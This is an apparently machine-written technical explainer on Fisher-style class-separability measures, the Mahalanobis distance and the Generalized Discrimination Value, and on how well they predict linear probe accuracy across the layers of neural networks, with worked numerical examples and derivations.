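# Class-separability measures such as the Fisher ratio as predictors of linear probe performance across layers

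## Linear probes, layers and the two kinds of scatter

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether a weighted sum of them is enough to recover some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence. A probe that works well at one layer of the network may do badly at another. A class-separability measure, computed from the same activations and labels, compares the distance between the class averages with the spread of the examples around those averages. The best-known family of such measures goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1936 wanted to tell plant species apart using a few measurements of their flowers. Researchers now compute these measures at every layer to forecast where a probe will do well, and sometimes how well.

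### Activations and layers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then modifies that vector. Each block computes a change and adds it to what is already there, which Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

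The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation holds 2,304 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the activation from the layer before, so activations at neighbouring layers tend to be similar. This is probably why probe performance usually changes smoothly with depth.

A model produces one activation per token at each layer, so getting one vector per text requires a readout. The usual choices are the last token's activation and the mean activation over all tokens.

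### Training and testing a probe

The experimenter runs labelled inputs through the network without changing it, stores the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier to them. For two classes this is nearly always logistic regression, which gives an input with activation $h$ the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

of belonging to the positive class. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so there are no false minima for the optimiser to get stuck in.

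The penalty and a held-out test set both matter because, with 2,304 numbers per activation and a few hundred examples, some plane will almost always split the training data perfectly, whatever the labels are. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene or keep quiet, gives a fairly complete procedure. It fits a penalised logistic regression to one layer and one token position, uses 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and chooses the layer without using the test data. As a control, it repeats the training on shuffled labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses a related control for probes of word properties. It gives each distinct word a random class, trains an identical probe on those classes, and subtracts that probe's accuracy from the original probe's accuracy.

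Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold and on how common each class is. If 95% of the examples are negative, a probe that always predicts "negative" has 95% accuracy. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on the threshold or the class balance. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

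Accuracy and AUROC usually move together across layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold on one collection of prompts and found that accuracy followed AUROC closely from layer to layer. In one model, though, with activations averaged over tokens, AUROC on a new benchmark was near 0.3 and accuracy fell below chance. An AUROC of 0.3 means the classes still separate, but with the sign reversed.

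### Probing layer by layer

The practice of putting a probe at every layer comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes had an error rate of 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the sixteenth. The error fell at every step but one, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77. The paper reports the same steady improvement in Inception v3, another large image network.

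A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, but it can hold that information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. Training pushes the last layer towards classes that a linear classifier can separate, and the earlier layers become partly separable as a by-product.

But Alain and Bengio probed for the same categories that the network had learned to output. A language model learns to predict the next token, and researchers usually probe it for some other property, so there is no particular reason to expect its last layer to be the best. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the layers of several language models on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned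 Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) found the highest probe AUROC somewhat later, at about 60 to 80% of depth in four Qwen3 models.

The layer where probes perform best also depends on the readout. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) covered 25 models and 13 datasets. It found that 61.1% of runs peaked in the early layers when the probe used averaged tokens, while 66.8% peaked in the late layers when it used the activation of a special summary token. No fixed rule about depth fits both results, which is why people want a way to find the best layer.

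A probe can score highly without detecting the property its labels describe. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probe accuracy at distinguishing three kinds of reasoning rose steadily to 100% at 80% of depth, but the whole effect came from differences in how the tasks were formatted. A separability measure on the same labels would also have been high because of those formatting differences.

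### Within-class and between-class scatter

Suppose there are $C$ classes, and class $c$ has $n_c$ activations with mean $\mu_c$. Let $\mu$ be the average of the class means. The within-class scatter is the covariance of activations around their own class mean, averaged over classes:

$$S_W = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The between-class scatter is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean:

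$$S_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top.$$

$S_W$ and $S_B$ are square matrices with one row and one column per coordinate of the activation. The diagonal holds variances and the other entries hold covariances. After projecting the activations onto any direction $w$, the variance within the classes is $w^\top S_W w$ and the variance between the class means is $w^\top S_B w$.

Some papers use sums instead of averages. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) computes both matrices at each layer of models for tabular data and weights each class by its number of examples, so larger classes count for more. If all classes are the same size, this weighting multiplies $S_W$ and $S_B$ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

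An example with six points in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Class A has the points (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 3), with mean (3, 2). Class B has the points (4, 0), (7, 3) and (10, 3), with mean (7, 2). The overall mean is (5, 2).

In both classes the deviations from the class mean are (−3, −2), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The variance of the first coordinate is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, that of the second is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, and the covariance is (6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 3. The class means lie 2 to the left and 2 to the right of the overall mean, at the same height. So

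$$S_W=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

### Fisher's criterion

Fisher's idea was to look for the direction along which the classes lie furthest apart relative to their own spread. That means maximising

$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top S_W\,w}.$$

At the maximum, calculus gives $S_B w = J\,S_W w$. With two classes, write $\delta$ for the difference of the class means. Then $S_B=\delta\delta^\top/4$, and $S_B w$ points along $\delta$ whatever $w$ is. So $S_W w$ must point along $\delta$ as well, and the best direction is

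$$w \propto S_W^{-1}\delta.$$

With more than two classes, the maximum of $J$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, uses this eigenvalue as the separability of the best linear probe.

In the example, $\delta$ = (4, 0) and $S_W^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to (2, −3). Here are the six points' scores along the line between the means and along Fisher's direction.

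| | Along $\delta$ (first coordinate only) | Along (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A scores | 0, 3, 6 | 0, −3, 3 |
| Class B scores | 4, 7, 10 | 8, 5, 11 |
| Gap between class means | 4 | 8 |
| Within-class variance | 6 | 6 |
| Gap divided by standard deviation | 1.63 | 3.27 |
| $J$ | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| AUROC on these six points | 8/9 | 1 |

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it is useless alone. But within each class it tends to rise and fall with the first coordinate, so subtracting a multiple of it cancels part of the first coordinate's noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a direction is the gap between the class means along it divided by the within-class standard deviation. The largest SNR over all directions, 3.27 here, is the Mahalanobis distance $\Delta=\sqrt{\delta^\top S_W^{-1}\delta}$.

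Many published probes use $\delta$ itself and leave out $S_W$. For instance, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) scores a model's attempts at a problem by projecting their activations onto the mean activation of passing attempts minus that of failing ones. Such a probe would get the values in the left-hand column of the table, whereas logistic regression can get values close to those in the right-hand column.

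Fisher's argument does not require bell-shaped classes, but predicting accuracy from $\Delta$ needs an assumption of that kind. Several quantities are called the "Fisher ratio", so it matters which one a paper computed. One of them, the trace ratio, divides the sum of the diagonal entries of $S_B$ by that of $S_W$ and ignores direction. Here it is 4/8 = 0.5.

### Why forecast a probe instead of training it

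The usual reason for computing a separability measure instead of training a probe at every layer is speed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fits a logistic probe at every layer, for two readouts, with five-fold cross-validation. For a model with 32 blocks, counting the input to the first block as a layer, that is 330 fits per label before any search for a good penalty. Class means and variances take one pass over the data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layer with a mean-difference probe for speed and kept logistic regression as a check. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), which uses activations to decide which language model should get a question, recommends a Fisher ratio as an efficient way to find separable layers.

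Forecasting a logistic probe's performance instead of training the probe may save little time, because the probe is itself quick to train. Running the network takes most of the time, and both methods require it. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could train on about 6,000 a second once they had stored the features on disk. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a different kind of layer score. Running 50 examples through a 7-billion-parameter model took 4.5 minutes on an ordinary processor, and the scoring then took under a second.

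Once the activations are saved to disk, fitting many probes is routine. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tried about 100 probe configurations per dataset. *RAPTOR* (2026) timed probes layer by layer on 36 combinations of model and dataset, with one processor worker per fit. A method that needs only class means was particularly fast. Logistic regression with a preset penalty was also fast, and only the search for a good penalty slowed the fitting. Some separability measures also take work to compute. The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of $S_W$, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for activations of 4,096 numbers.

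Batra and colleagues object to the resources that labelled sweeps over all layers require, and their own layer score uses no labels. A Fisher ratio needs a label for every example, so it doesn't reduce the labelling. With one model and a handful of labels, saving time is a weak reason to use the ratio, and training the probes is sensible. The reason gets stronger with hundreds of candidate models or thousands of labels.

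A better reason to use $\Delta$ is that it is an explicit formula, so one can work out how it changes when the noise doubles or the number of examples halves. A trained probe only gives a score for the case at hand.

The formula also helps to explain why a probe fails. An AUROC of 0.6 may mean that the class means nearly coincide, that they are far apart but the noise lies along the same direction, or that a good direction exists but there were too few examples to find it. Each of these affects $\delta$ and $S_W$ differently. *Convergent Evolution* gives an example of the noise problem. Two sets of number representations can carry a periodic signal of exactly the same strength and still give vastly different probe accuracies, because accuracy also depends on which dimensions the within-class noise occupies.

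### Forecasting the number and forecasting the order

A quantitative forecast predicts a probe's accuracy or AUROC, say 0.87 at layer 14, while rank agreement requires only that the measure put the layers in the same order as the trained probes do. If three layers have forecasts of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 and measured values of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71, the order is perfect even though every forecast is badly off. Getting the order right is also much easier, because any increasing function of a good measure ranks the layers equally well, whereas predicting the values requires the right formula and an unbiased estimate to put into it.

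The opposite failure also happens, where a forecast is close to the true value at each layer but ranks the layers wrongly. This is likely when performance varies little across layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared ten depths in three language models and found that, for a given model and concept, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. A forecast with an error of 0.02 at each of these layers would be very accurate but could still rank them in the wrong order.

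Sometimes the layers have hardly any true ranking for a separability measure to recover. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its selection from the model's top eight layers on 50 splits of the data, and the most frequently selected layer was chosen only 16 times. On an artificial benchmark in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), several late layers reached an AUROC of 1.000, so the choice of best layer among them was arbitrary.

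Selection regret measures how well a separability measure works for choosing a layer. It is the probe performance at the best layer minus the performance at the layer chosen using the measure. If probe performance varies little across layers, regret is small for almost any choice. If it varies sharply, a measure can correlate well with probe performance overall and still miss the peak. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) reports a separability statistic that requires no trained classifier and correlated positively with layerwise probe AUROC in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the paper does not present it as a reliable rule for choosing layers.

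## The different quantities called a Fisher ratio

Some Fisher ratios summarize the spread within classes as one number for all the activations, while others use the spread along each direction separately. Training a linear probe fits its direction to the data, so a measure that doesn't account for direction may predict the probe's performance poorly.

### Ratios of total variance

In symbols, the trace ratio is $\text{tr}(S_B)/\text{tr}(S_W)$, where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two classes with covariance matrices $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$, a common form is

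$$J=\frac{|\delta|^2}{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_0+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_1},$$

which is twice the trace ratio. From here on, $J$ without a direction in brackets means this quantity, and $J(w)$ is still Fisher's criterion for the direction $w$. The six points worked through earlier have $J$ = 16/(8 + 8) = 1.

The same quantity goes by several names. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the "discriminant" of two classes and puts the nuclear norm of each covariance matrix in the denominator. The nuclear norm of a covariance matrix equals its trace, so this is $J$. The paper takes the idea from linear discriminant analysis, which is built on Fisher's direction, and the trace form probably got Fisher's name through this kind of borrowing.

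Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks a "separation" curve through the layers of 35 language models for seven concepts, among them sentiment and negation. At each layer it is

$$S=\frac{|\delta|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_0+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_1)}}=\sqrt{2J}.$$

Henry states that this measure is not Fisher's criterion. It divides by the total spread rather than the spread along the direction that separates the classes, so two layers with the same $S$ can allow different accuracies. Henry does not use the Mahalanobis distance because estimating and inverting a covariance matrix in such high dimensions is unstable without shrinkage.

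The Calinski–Harabasz index, used in cluster analysis, is the trace ratio times $(N-C)/(C-1)$ for $N$ examples in $C$ equal groups, so it grows with the size of the dataset. A trace ratio of 0.1 between two classes gives an index of about 20 for 200 examples and about 200 for 2,000. *Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology* (Gourgoulias, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) used the index as a baseline that needs no labels, computing it on ten clusters found by an algorithm. Its values therefore measure how clumped the embeddings are rather than how far apart the labelled classes are.

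Sometimes a paper's formula fits more than one of these ratios. In *EMOTION2SKILL*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) define Fisher's ratio as $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}/\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$, which could mean the trace ratio or a ratio along one direction. They classified texts into 27 emotions using activations from Qwen3-8B. The ratio fell from 1.52 at layer 20 to 1.21 at layer 22, while accuracy rose from 21.7% to 30.5%. Their classifier picked the emotion whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to the activation, so this result doesn't directly test whether the ratio predicts the accuracy of a trained probe.

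### Measures that use the full covariance

The Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$ handles the spread differently. Choose axes along which the within-class noise is uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_j$ be the within-class variance along axis $j$ and $\delta_j$ the gap between the class means along it. Then

$$\Delta^2=\sum_j\frac{\delta_j^2}{\lambda_j},\qquad J=\frac{\sum_j\delta_j^2}{2\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

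$\Delta$ divides the gap along each axis by the noise along that axis, then sums the results. $J$ sums the gaps and the noise separately across all axes, then divides the total gap by the total noise. A small gap along an axis with very little noise can therefore make $\Delta$ large and have almost no effect on $J$.

Two related measures work for any number of classes. One is the largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$, which is the largest value of $J(w)$ over all directions. The other is $\text{tr}(S_W^{-1}S_B)$, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the average squared Mahalanobis distance from a class mean to the overall mean. With two classes, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so both measures equal $\Delta^2/4$. The H-score, a measure for ranking pretrained models, replaces $S_W$ in the trace with the total covariance.

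With more than two classes, neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace is enough to determine probe accuracy. Suppose there are three Gaussian classes and $S_W$ is the identity matrix. If two of the class means coincide and the third lies 6 away, the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both 8. No probe can tell the two coinciding classes apart, so accuracy can't exceed about 67%. If the means instead form an equilateral triangle with sides of 4.9, the trace is still 8 and the largest eigenvalue falls to 4, but accuracy is above 98%. The largest eigenvalue measures separation along only one direction, and separating ten classes may require up to nine directions.

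The SNR of a direction $w$ is the simplest of these quantities because it uses only one projected number per example. For two classes, its square is $4J(w)$. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) uses a one-dimensional "Fisher discriminant ratio", the squared gap between two means divided by the sum of the two variances, which is half the squared SNR. The paper applies this ratio to the total attention that a word receives from the rest of its sentence, and compares sentence patterns such as "She gave him a book" and "She painted the wall red". Each sentence gives a single number, so no information about direction can be lost, and $J$, the SNR and $\Delta$ all carry the same information.

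For full activations, the SNR along $\delta$ describes a mean-difference probe. It never exceeds $\Delta$, and it equals $\Delta$ only when $\delta$ lies along one of the axes of the within-class noise.

### Equal J, different accuracy

Suppose activations have two coordinates, uncorrelated within each class, with within-class variances of 1 and 9, and the class means are 2 apart. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, the accuracy of the best linear probe depends only on $\Delta$. The table lists this accuracy for three directions of the mean difference.

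| Mean difference $\delta$ | $J$ | SNR along $\delta$ | $\Delta$ | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 84% |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 77% |
| (0, 2) | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 63% |

$J$ is 4/(10 + 10) = 0.2 in every row, because the length of $\delta$ and the total variance are the same. In the middle row, a mean-difference probe would reach 67% accuracy, while a probe that accounts for $S_W$ would reach 77%.

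Unequal noise is not the only problem. Suppose the within-class noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all $k$ dimensions. Then $\Delta^2=|\delta|^2/\sigma^2$ and $J=|\delta|^2/(2k\sigma^2)$, so

$$\Delta^2=2kJ.$$

When $J$ is 0.2, the best accuracy is 67% in 2 dimensions, 84% in 10 and 99.9% in 100. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a $J$ of only 0.001 would be enough for 86%. $J$ is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy unless one also knows how many dimensions the noise is spread over.

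For general noise, the formulas for $\Delta$ and $J$ give limits on both sides:

$$2J\,\frac{\text{tr}(S_W)}{\lambda_{\max}(S_W)}\;\le\;\Delta^2\;\le\;2J\,\frac{\text{tr}(S_W)}{\lambda_{\min}(S_W)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances along any axis. In the two-coordinate example the limits on $\Delta^2$ are 0.44 and 4, and the bottom and top rows of the table reach them exactly. If the noise is isotropic, both limits equal $2kJ$.

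Henry also measures "coherence", the share of total variance along the leading principal direction, and considers a concept well formed when separation and coherence are both high. But when the classes lie close together, nearly all of the variance is within-class noise, and the lower limit on $\Delta$ is roughly $S$ divided by the square root of the coherence. Higher coherence therefore reduces this lower limit at a given $S$. Henry warns that the leading direction may reflect spread within the classes rather than the gap between them.

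### Between-class power in number embeddings

*Convergent Evolution* reports a case in trained models where the between-class variance was large but a linear probe was useless. The study took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, the vectors a model looks up for these tokens before its first layer, and trained a ten-class linear probe to predict each number's last digit. It also took a Fourier transform of the embeddings along the number line, where a peak at period 10 means that some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers.

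The study proves that $\text{tr}(S_B)=\Phi_T/N$, where $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, and $N$ is the count of numbers. The power at all other nonzero frequencies, divided by $N$, equals $\text{tr}(S_W)$. The spectrum therefore determines the trace ratio but contains no information about which directions the noise occupies.

When a Transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, the LSTM had more power at period 10, but its largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$ was two orders of magnitude smaller. The LSTM's probe stayed at chance, while the Transformer's probe reached a Cohen's kappa of 85. Kappa rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so with ten equal classes a kappa of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

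Raw power is a weak basis for comparing two models because doubling every embedding quadruples it. The study's plotted spectra avoid this problem by dividing by the median power, and the LSTM's peaks were still more prominent. A test on the Transformer alone supports the same conclusion. Replacing every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers left the spectrum nearly unchanged, but the probe's kappa fell from 85.4 to chance.

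The study also bounds the largest eigenvalue. Let $\text{cond}(S_W)=\lambda_{\max}(S_W)/\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ be the condition number of the within-class scatter. Then

$$\frac{1}{(T-1)\,\text{cond}(S_W)}\cdot\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}(S_W^{-1}S_B)\;\le\;\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}.$$

The upper bound holds because the between-class variance along any unit direction is at most $\text{tr}(S_B)$ and the within-class variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$. The lower bound holds because the $T$ class means span at most $T-1$ dimensions, so the between-class variance along some direction is at least $\text{tr}(S_B)/(T-1)$, while the within-class variance along it is at most $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)$. With two classes, these are the bounds on $\Delta^2$ above in different notation.

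The upper bound is $(T-1)\,\text{cond}(S_W)$ times the lower bound. The LSTM's condition number was 8,569, so at period 10 the upper bound is about 77,000 times the lower one, and the range is far too wide for a forecast. When the experimenters added residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, the condition number fell to 1,048 and kappa rose to 39.

I would not conclude from this that a high condition number makes probes fail.

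Both the 84% case and the 63% case in the two-coordinate example have a condition number of 9. A high condition number means that noise could obscure the signal, but whether it does depends on where the class means lie.

The eigenvalue also can't be computed directly from these embeddings. They have 1,024 coordinates and there are only 1,000 numbers in ten classes, so $S_W$ has rank at most 990 and no inverse. One has to project the embeddings onto fewer dimensions first.

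The study also states that without any between-class power, no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of logistic regression on balanced classes, because zero weights are optimal when the class means coincide, but not of every linear classifier. For example, if class A has the values −1, −1 and 2, and class B has the values 1, 1 and −2, both means are 0. Every measure in this section that compares means is then 0, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six points correctly.

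### The Generalized Discrimination Value

The Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV) replaces variances with average distances between pairs of points. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced it to compare layers without training a classifier. The calculation standardises each of the $D$ coordinates over the whole dataset to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then halves it. It then takes the average Euclidean distance $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ between points of the same class and the average distance $\bar d_{\text{between}}$ between points of different classes:

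$$\text{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left(\bar d_{\text{within}}-\bar d_{\text{between}}\right).$$

With more than two classes, the within-class distance is averaged over classes and the between-class distance over pairs of classes. Randomly shuffled labels give a GDV of 0, and perfect separation gives −1.

The GDV turns out to be close to a function of $J$. In high dimensions, distances often vary little from pair to pair, so the average distance is close to the square root of the average squared distance. The average squared distance is $2\,\text{tr}(S_W)$ within classes and $2\,\text{tr}(S_W)+|\delta|^2$ between them. For two classes of equal size, some algebra then gives

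$$\text{GDV}\approx-\frac{\sqrt{1+J}-1}{\sqrt{2+J}},$$

with $J$ computed on the standardised coordinates.

The approximation works well even on the two-dimensional examples in the original paper. Both have Gaussian classes centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a variance of 0.04 per coordinate, $J$ is 12.5, the formula gives −0.70, and Schilling and colleagues report −0.72. With a variance of 1, $J$ is 0.5, and the formula and the reported value are both −0.14. A linear probe would classify 76% of points from these overlapping classes correctly, although a GDV of −0.14 looks poor on a scale that runs to −1.

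Schilling and colleagues considered the Mahalanobis distance but chose the Euclidean distance. They argued that the main problem with Euclidean distance is that coordinates have different scales, and that standardising each coordinate already removes it. Standardising does equalise the scales, but it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place.

### What leaves each measure unchanged

Rotating the activation space preserves lengths and traces, so it doesn't affect the trace ratio. It does affect the GDV, because the GDV standardises each coordinate separately and a rotation mixes the coordinates.

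| Measure | Rotation | Overall scale | Separate scale for each coordinate | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ratio, $J$, Henry's $S$ | same | same | changes | changes |
| SNR along $\delta$ | same | same | changes | changes |
| GDV | changes | same | same | changes |
| $\Delta$, largest eigenvalue and trace of $S_W^{-1}S_B$ | same | same | same | same |

The last column matters most for predicting probe performance. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every activation $h$ into $Ah$, then a probe with weights $(A^{-1})^\top w$ gives the same scores that $w$ gave before, so the map doesn't change the best performance a linear probe can achieve. Penalizing large weights during training does make the trained probe depend somewhat on the scale of the activations.

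To test how random linear maps affect the GDV, Schilling and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets with two to ten dimensions and an average GDV of −0.115, then multiplied each by a random matrix. The GDV changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, and by +0.008 on average. They concluded that a random linear map can improve or degrade the separability of classes. But these maps would not change how well a linear probe could separate the classes, because a random square matrix is almost certainly invertible.

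This makes one of their main findings harder to interpret. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the GDV did not improve over roughly the first five layers and sometimes got worse. They took this to mean that the network has to merge classes temporarily before it can separate them. The GDV was about −0.03 at the input and −0.1 after its steepest fall, so the whole change was no larger than a random linear map could produce in the artificial data. A probe at each layer would have shown whether any linearly available information was lost.

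Invariance matters in language models because a few dimensions can have far larger variances than the rest. Henry notes that such "rogue" dimensions dominate the trace. Suppose 1,000 coordinates have a within-class variance of 1 and one more has a variance of 10,000, all uncorrelated. If the classes differ by 2 in one of the ordinary coordinates, $\Delta$ is 2 and the best accuracy is 84%, but $J$ is only 0.00018. If they differ by 50 in the high-variance coordinate instead, $J$ is 0.11, about 600 times larger, but the best accuracy is only 60%. In the first case, a layer that only increased the noise in the high-variance coordinate would lower $J$ without making the best probe any worse.

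Standardising each coordinate first, as the GDV does, fixes this example but doesn't account for noise that several coordinates share. Suppose two coordinates each have a within-class variance of 1, and their within-class correlation is 0.9. If the class means differ by 0.5 in both coordinates with the same sign, $\Delta$ is 0.51 and the best accuracy is 60%. If the two differences have opposite signs, the shared noise cancels, $\Delta$ is 2.24, and the best accuracy is 87%. $J$ is 0.125 in both cases, and standardising doesn't change it because the coordinates already have equal variances.

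### Phrasal and prepositional verbs in BERT

*Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models* (Kissane, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) compared the GDV with trained probes on activations from BERT, an early language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. The two classes were phrasal verbs such as "give up" and prepositional verbs such as "look at", in sentences from the British National Corpus.

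The GDV of the verb's own activation was at best −0.049, at layer 3. The probes did far better, with logistic regression reaching an accuracy of 0.99 at layer 6 and a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin) reaching 0.99 at layer 8. The training set had 3,990 examples and the test set 1,145. No verb-particle combination appeared in both, though the verbs "get", "look" and "take" did, with different particles. The test set had only nine combinations, so the 0.99 accuracies were measured on less varied data than the number of sentences suggests.

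Kissane and colleagues suggest that the two classes may be "non-linearly separable", so the GDV shows little separation because it measures only linear separability, while the probes detect a more complicated structure. But both of their probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, use flat boundaries. If separating the classes required a curved boundary, neither probe should have reached 0.99 on held-out sentences.

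The simpler explanation is that the GDV leaves out the covariance and averages over dimensions. By the approximation above, a GDV of −0.049 corresponds to a $J$ of about 0.15 on standardised coordinates. If all 768 coordinates were uncorrelated and equally noisy, $\Delta^2=2kJ$ would give a $\Delta$ of about 15, which means almost no errors. About 73 such coordinates would be enough for 99% accuracy, but two would allow at most 65%. BERT's coordinates are certainly correlated, so these figures aren't estimates for BERT, but they show that a GDV near zero is compatible with almost any linear accuracy. The study doesn't report $\Delta$, which would test this explanation directly.

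The GDV was also poor at ranking the layers by probe accuracy. At layers 3 and 4, where it indicated the best separation, logistic regression had an accuracy of only 0.80 to 0.84. A lower GDV means better separation, so if it agreed with the probes, it would correlate negatively with their accuracy across layers. For verb activations, the Spearman correlation was +0.32 with logistic regression accuracy and +0.26 with support vector machine accuracy. For activations averaged over the sentence, the correlations had the expected sign, at −0.44 and −0.52 respectively. None of the four correlations was statistically significant, but with so few layers only a strong one would have been.

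## From separability to accuracy when classes are Gaussian

The accuracies in the Gaussian examples above all come from one formula. If two classes are equally common and have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, the best accuracy and AUROC of any linear probe are

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right),\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

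where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) falls below $x$.

### Deriving the two formulas

A probe with weights $w$ turns each activation $h$ into a score $w\cdot h$. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers is Gaussian, so the scores in each class follow a bell curve. The two curves have the same standard deviation, $\sqrt{w^\top S_W w}$, and their means are $w\cdot\delta$ apart.

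The classes are equally common and equally spread, so the best threshold is halfway between their centres. The probe misclassifies an example when its score is more than half the gap from its own class's centre, in the direction of the other class. Half the gap is SNR/2 standard deviations, so the error probability in each class is $\Phi(-\text{SNR}/2)$, and the accuracy along $w$ is $\Phi(\text{SNR}/2)$.

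The remaining step is to choose $w$. The SNR is largest along Fisher's direction, where it equals $\Delta$, and that gives the accuracy formula.

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The positive score minus the negative score is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top S_W w$, because the variances of independent variables add. AUROC is therefore $\Phi(\text{SNR}/\sqrt2)$, and the same choice of $w$ maximises it. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) give this proof in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* and note that it relies on textbook statistics.

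A curved boundary would not help. Under these assumptions the log-odds of the positive class are exactly

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid h)}{P(0\mid h)}=\delta^\top S_W^{-1}(h-m),$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the class means. This is a linear function of $h$, so the ideal classifier is itself a linear probe. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, state the corresponding limit for AUROC, which no classifier of any kind can exceed. The log-odds also have exactly the form that logistic regression fits, so with enough data a logistic probe finds Fisher's direction without computing a covariance matrix.

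We can check the formula quickly on the six points from the first section, although they are hardly Gaussian. Along the line between the means, the SNR is 1.63, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.88, while the actual value is 0.89. Along Fisher's direction, it gives 0.99, and the actual value is 1. With only six points, the agreement would not normally be this close.

These formulas require $\Delta$, but it can be computed from $J$ if the noise is isotropic in $k$ dimensions. In that case, $\Delta^2=2kJ$, so the best accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{kJ/2})$.

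### Where the curve flattens

| $\Delta$ | Best accuracy | Errors per 1,000 examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 309 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 159 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 67 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98% | 23 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.99999 |

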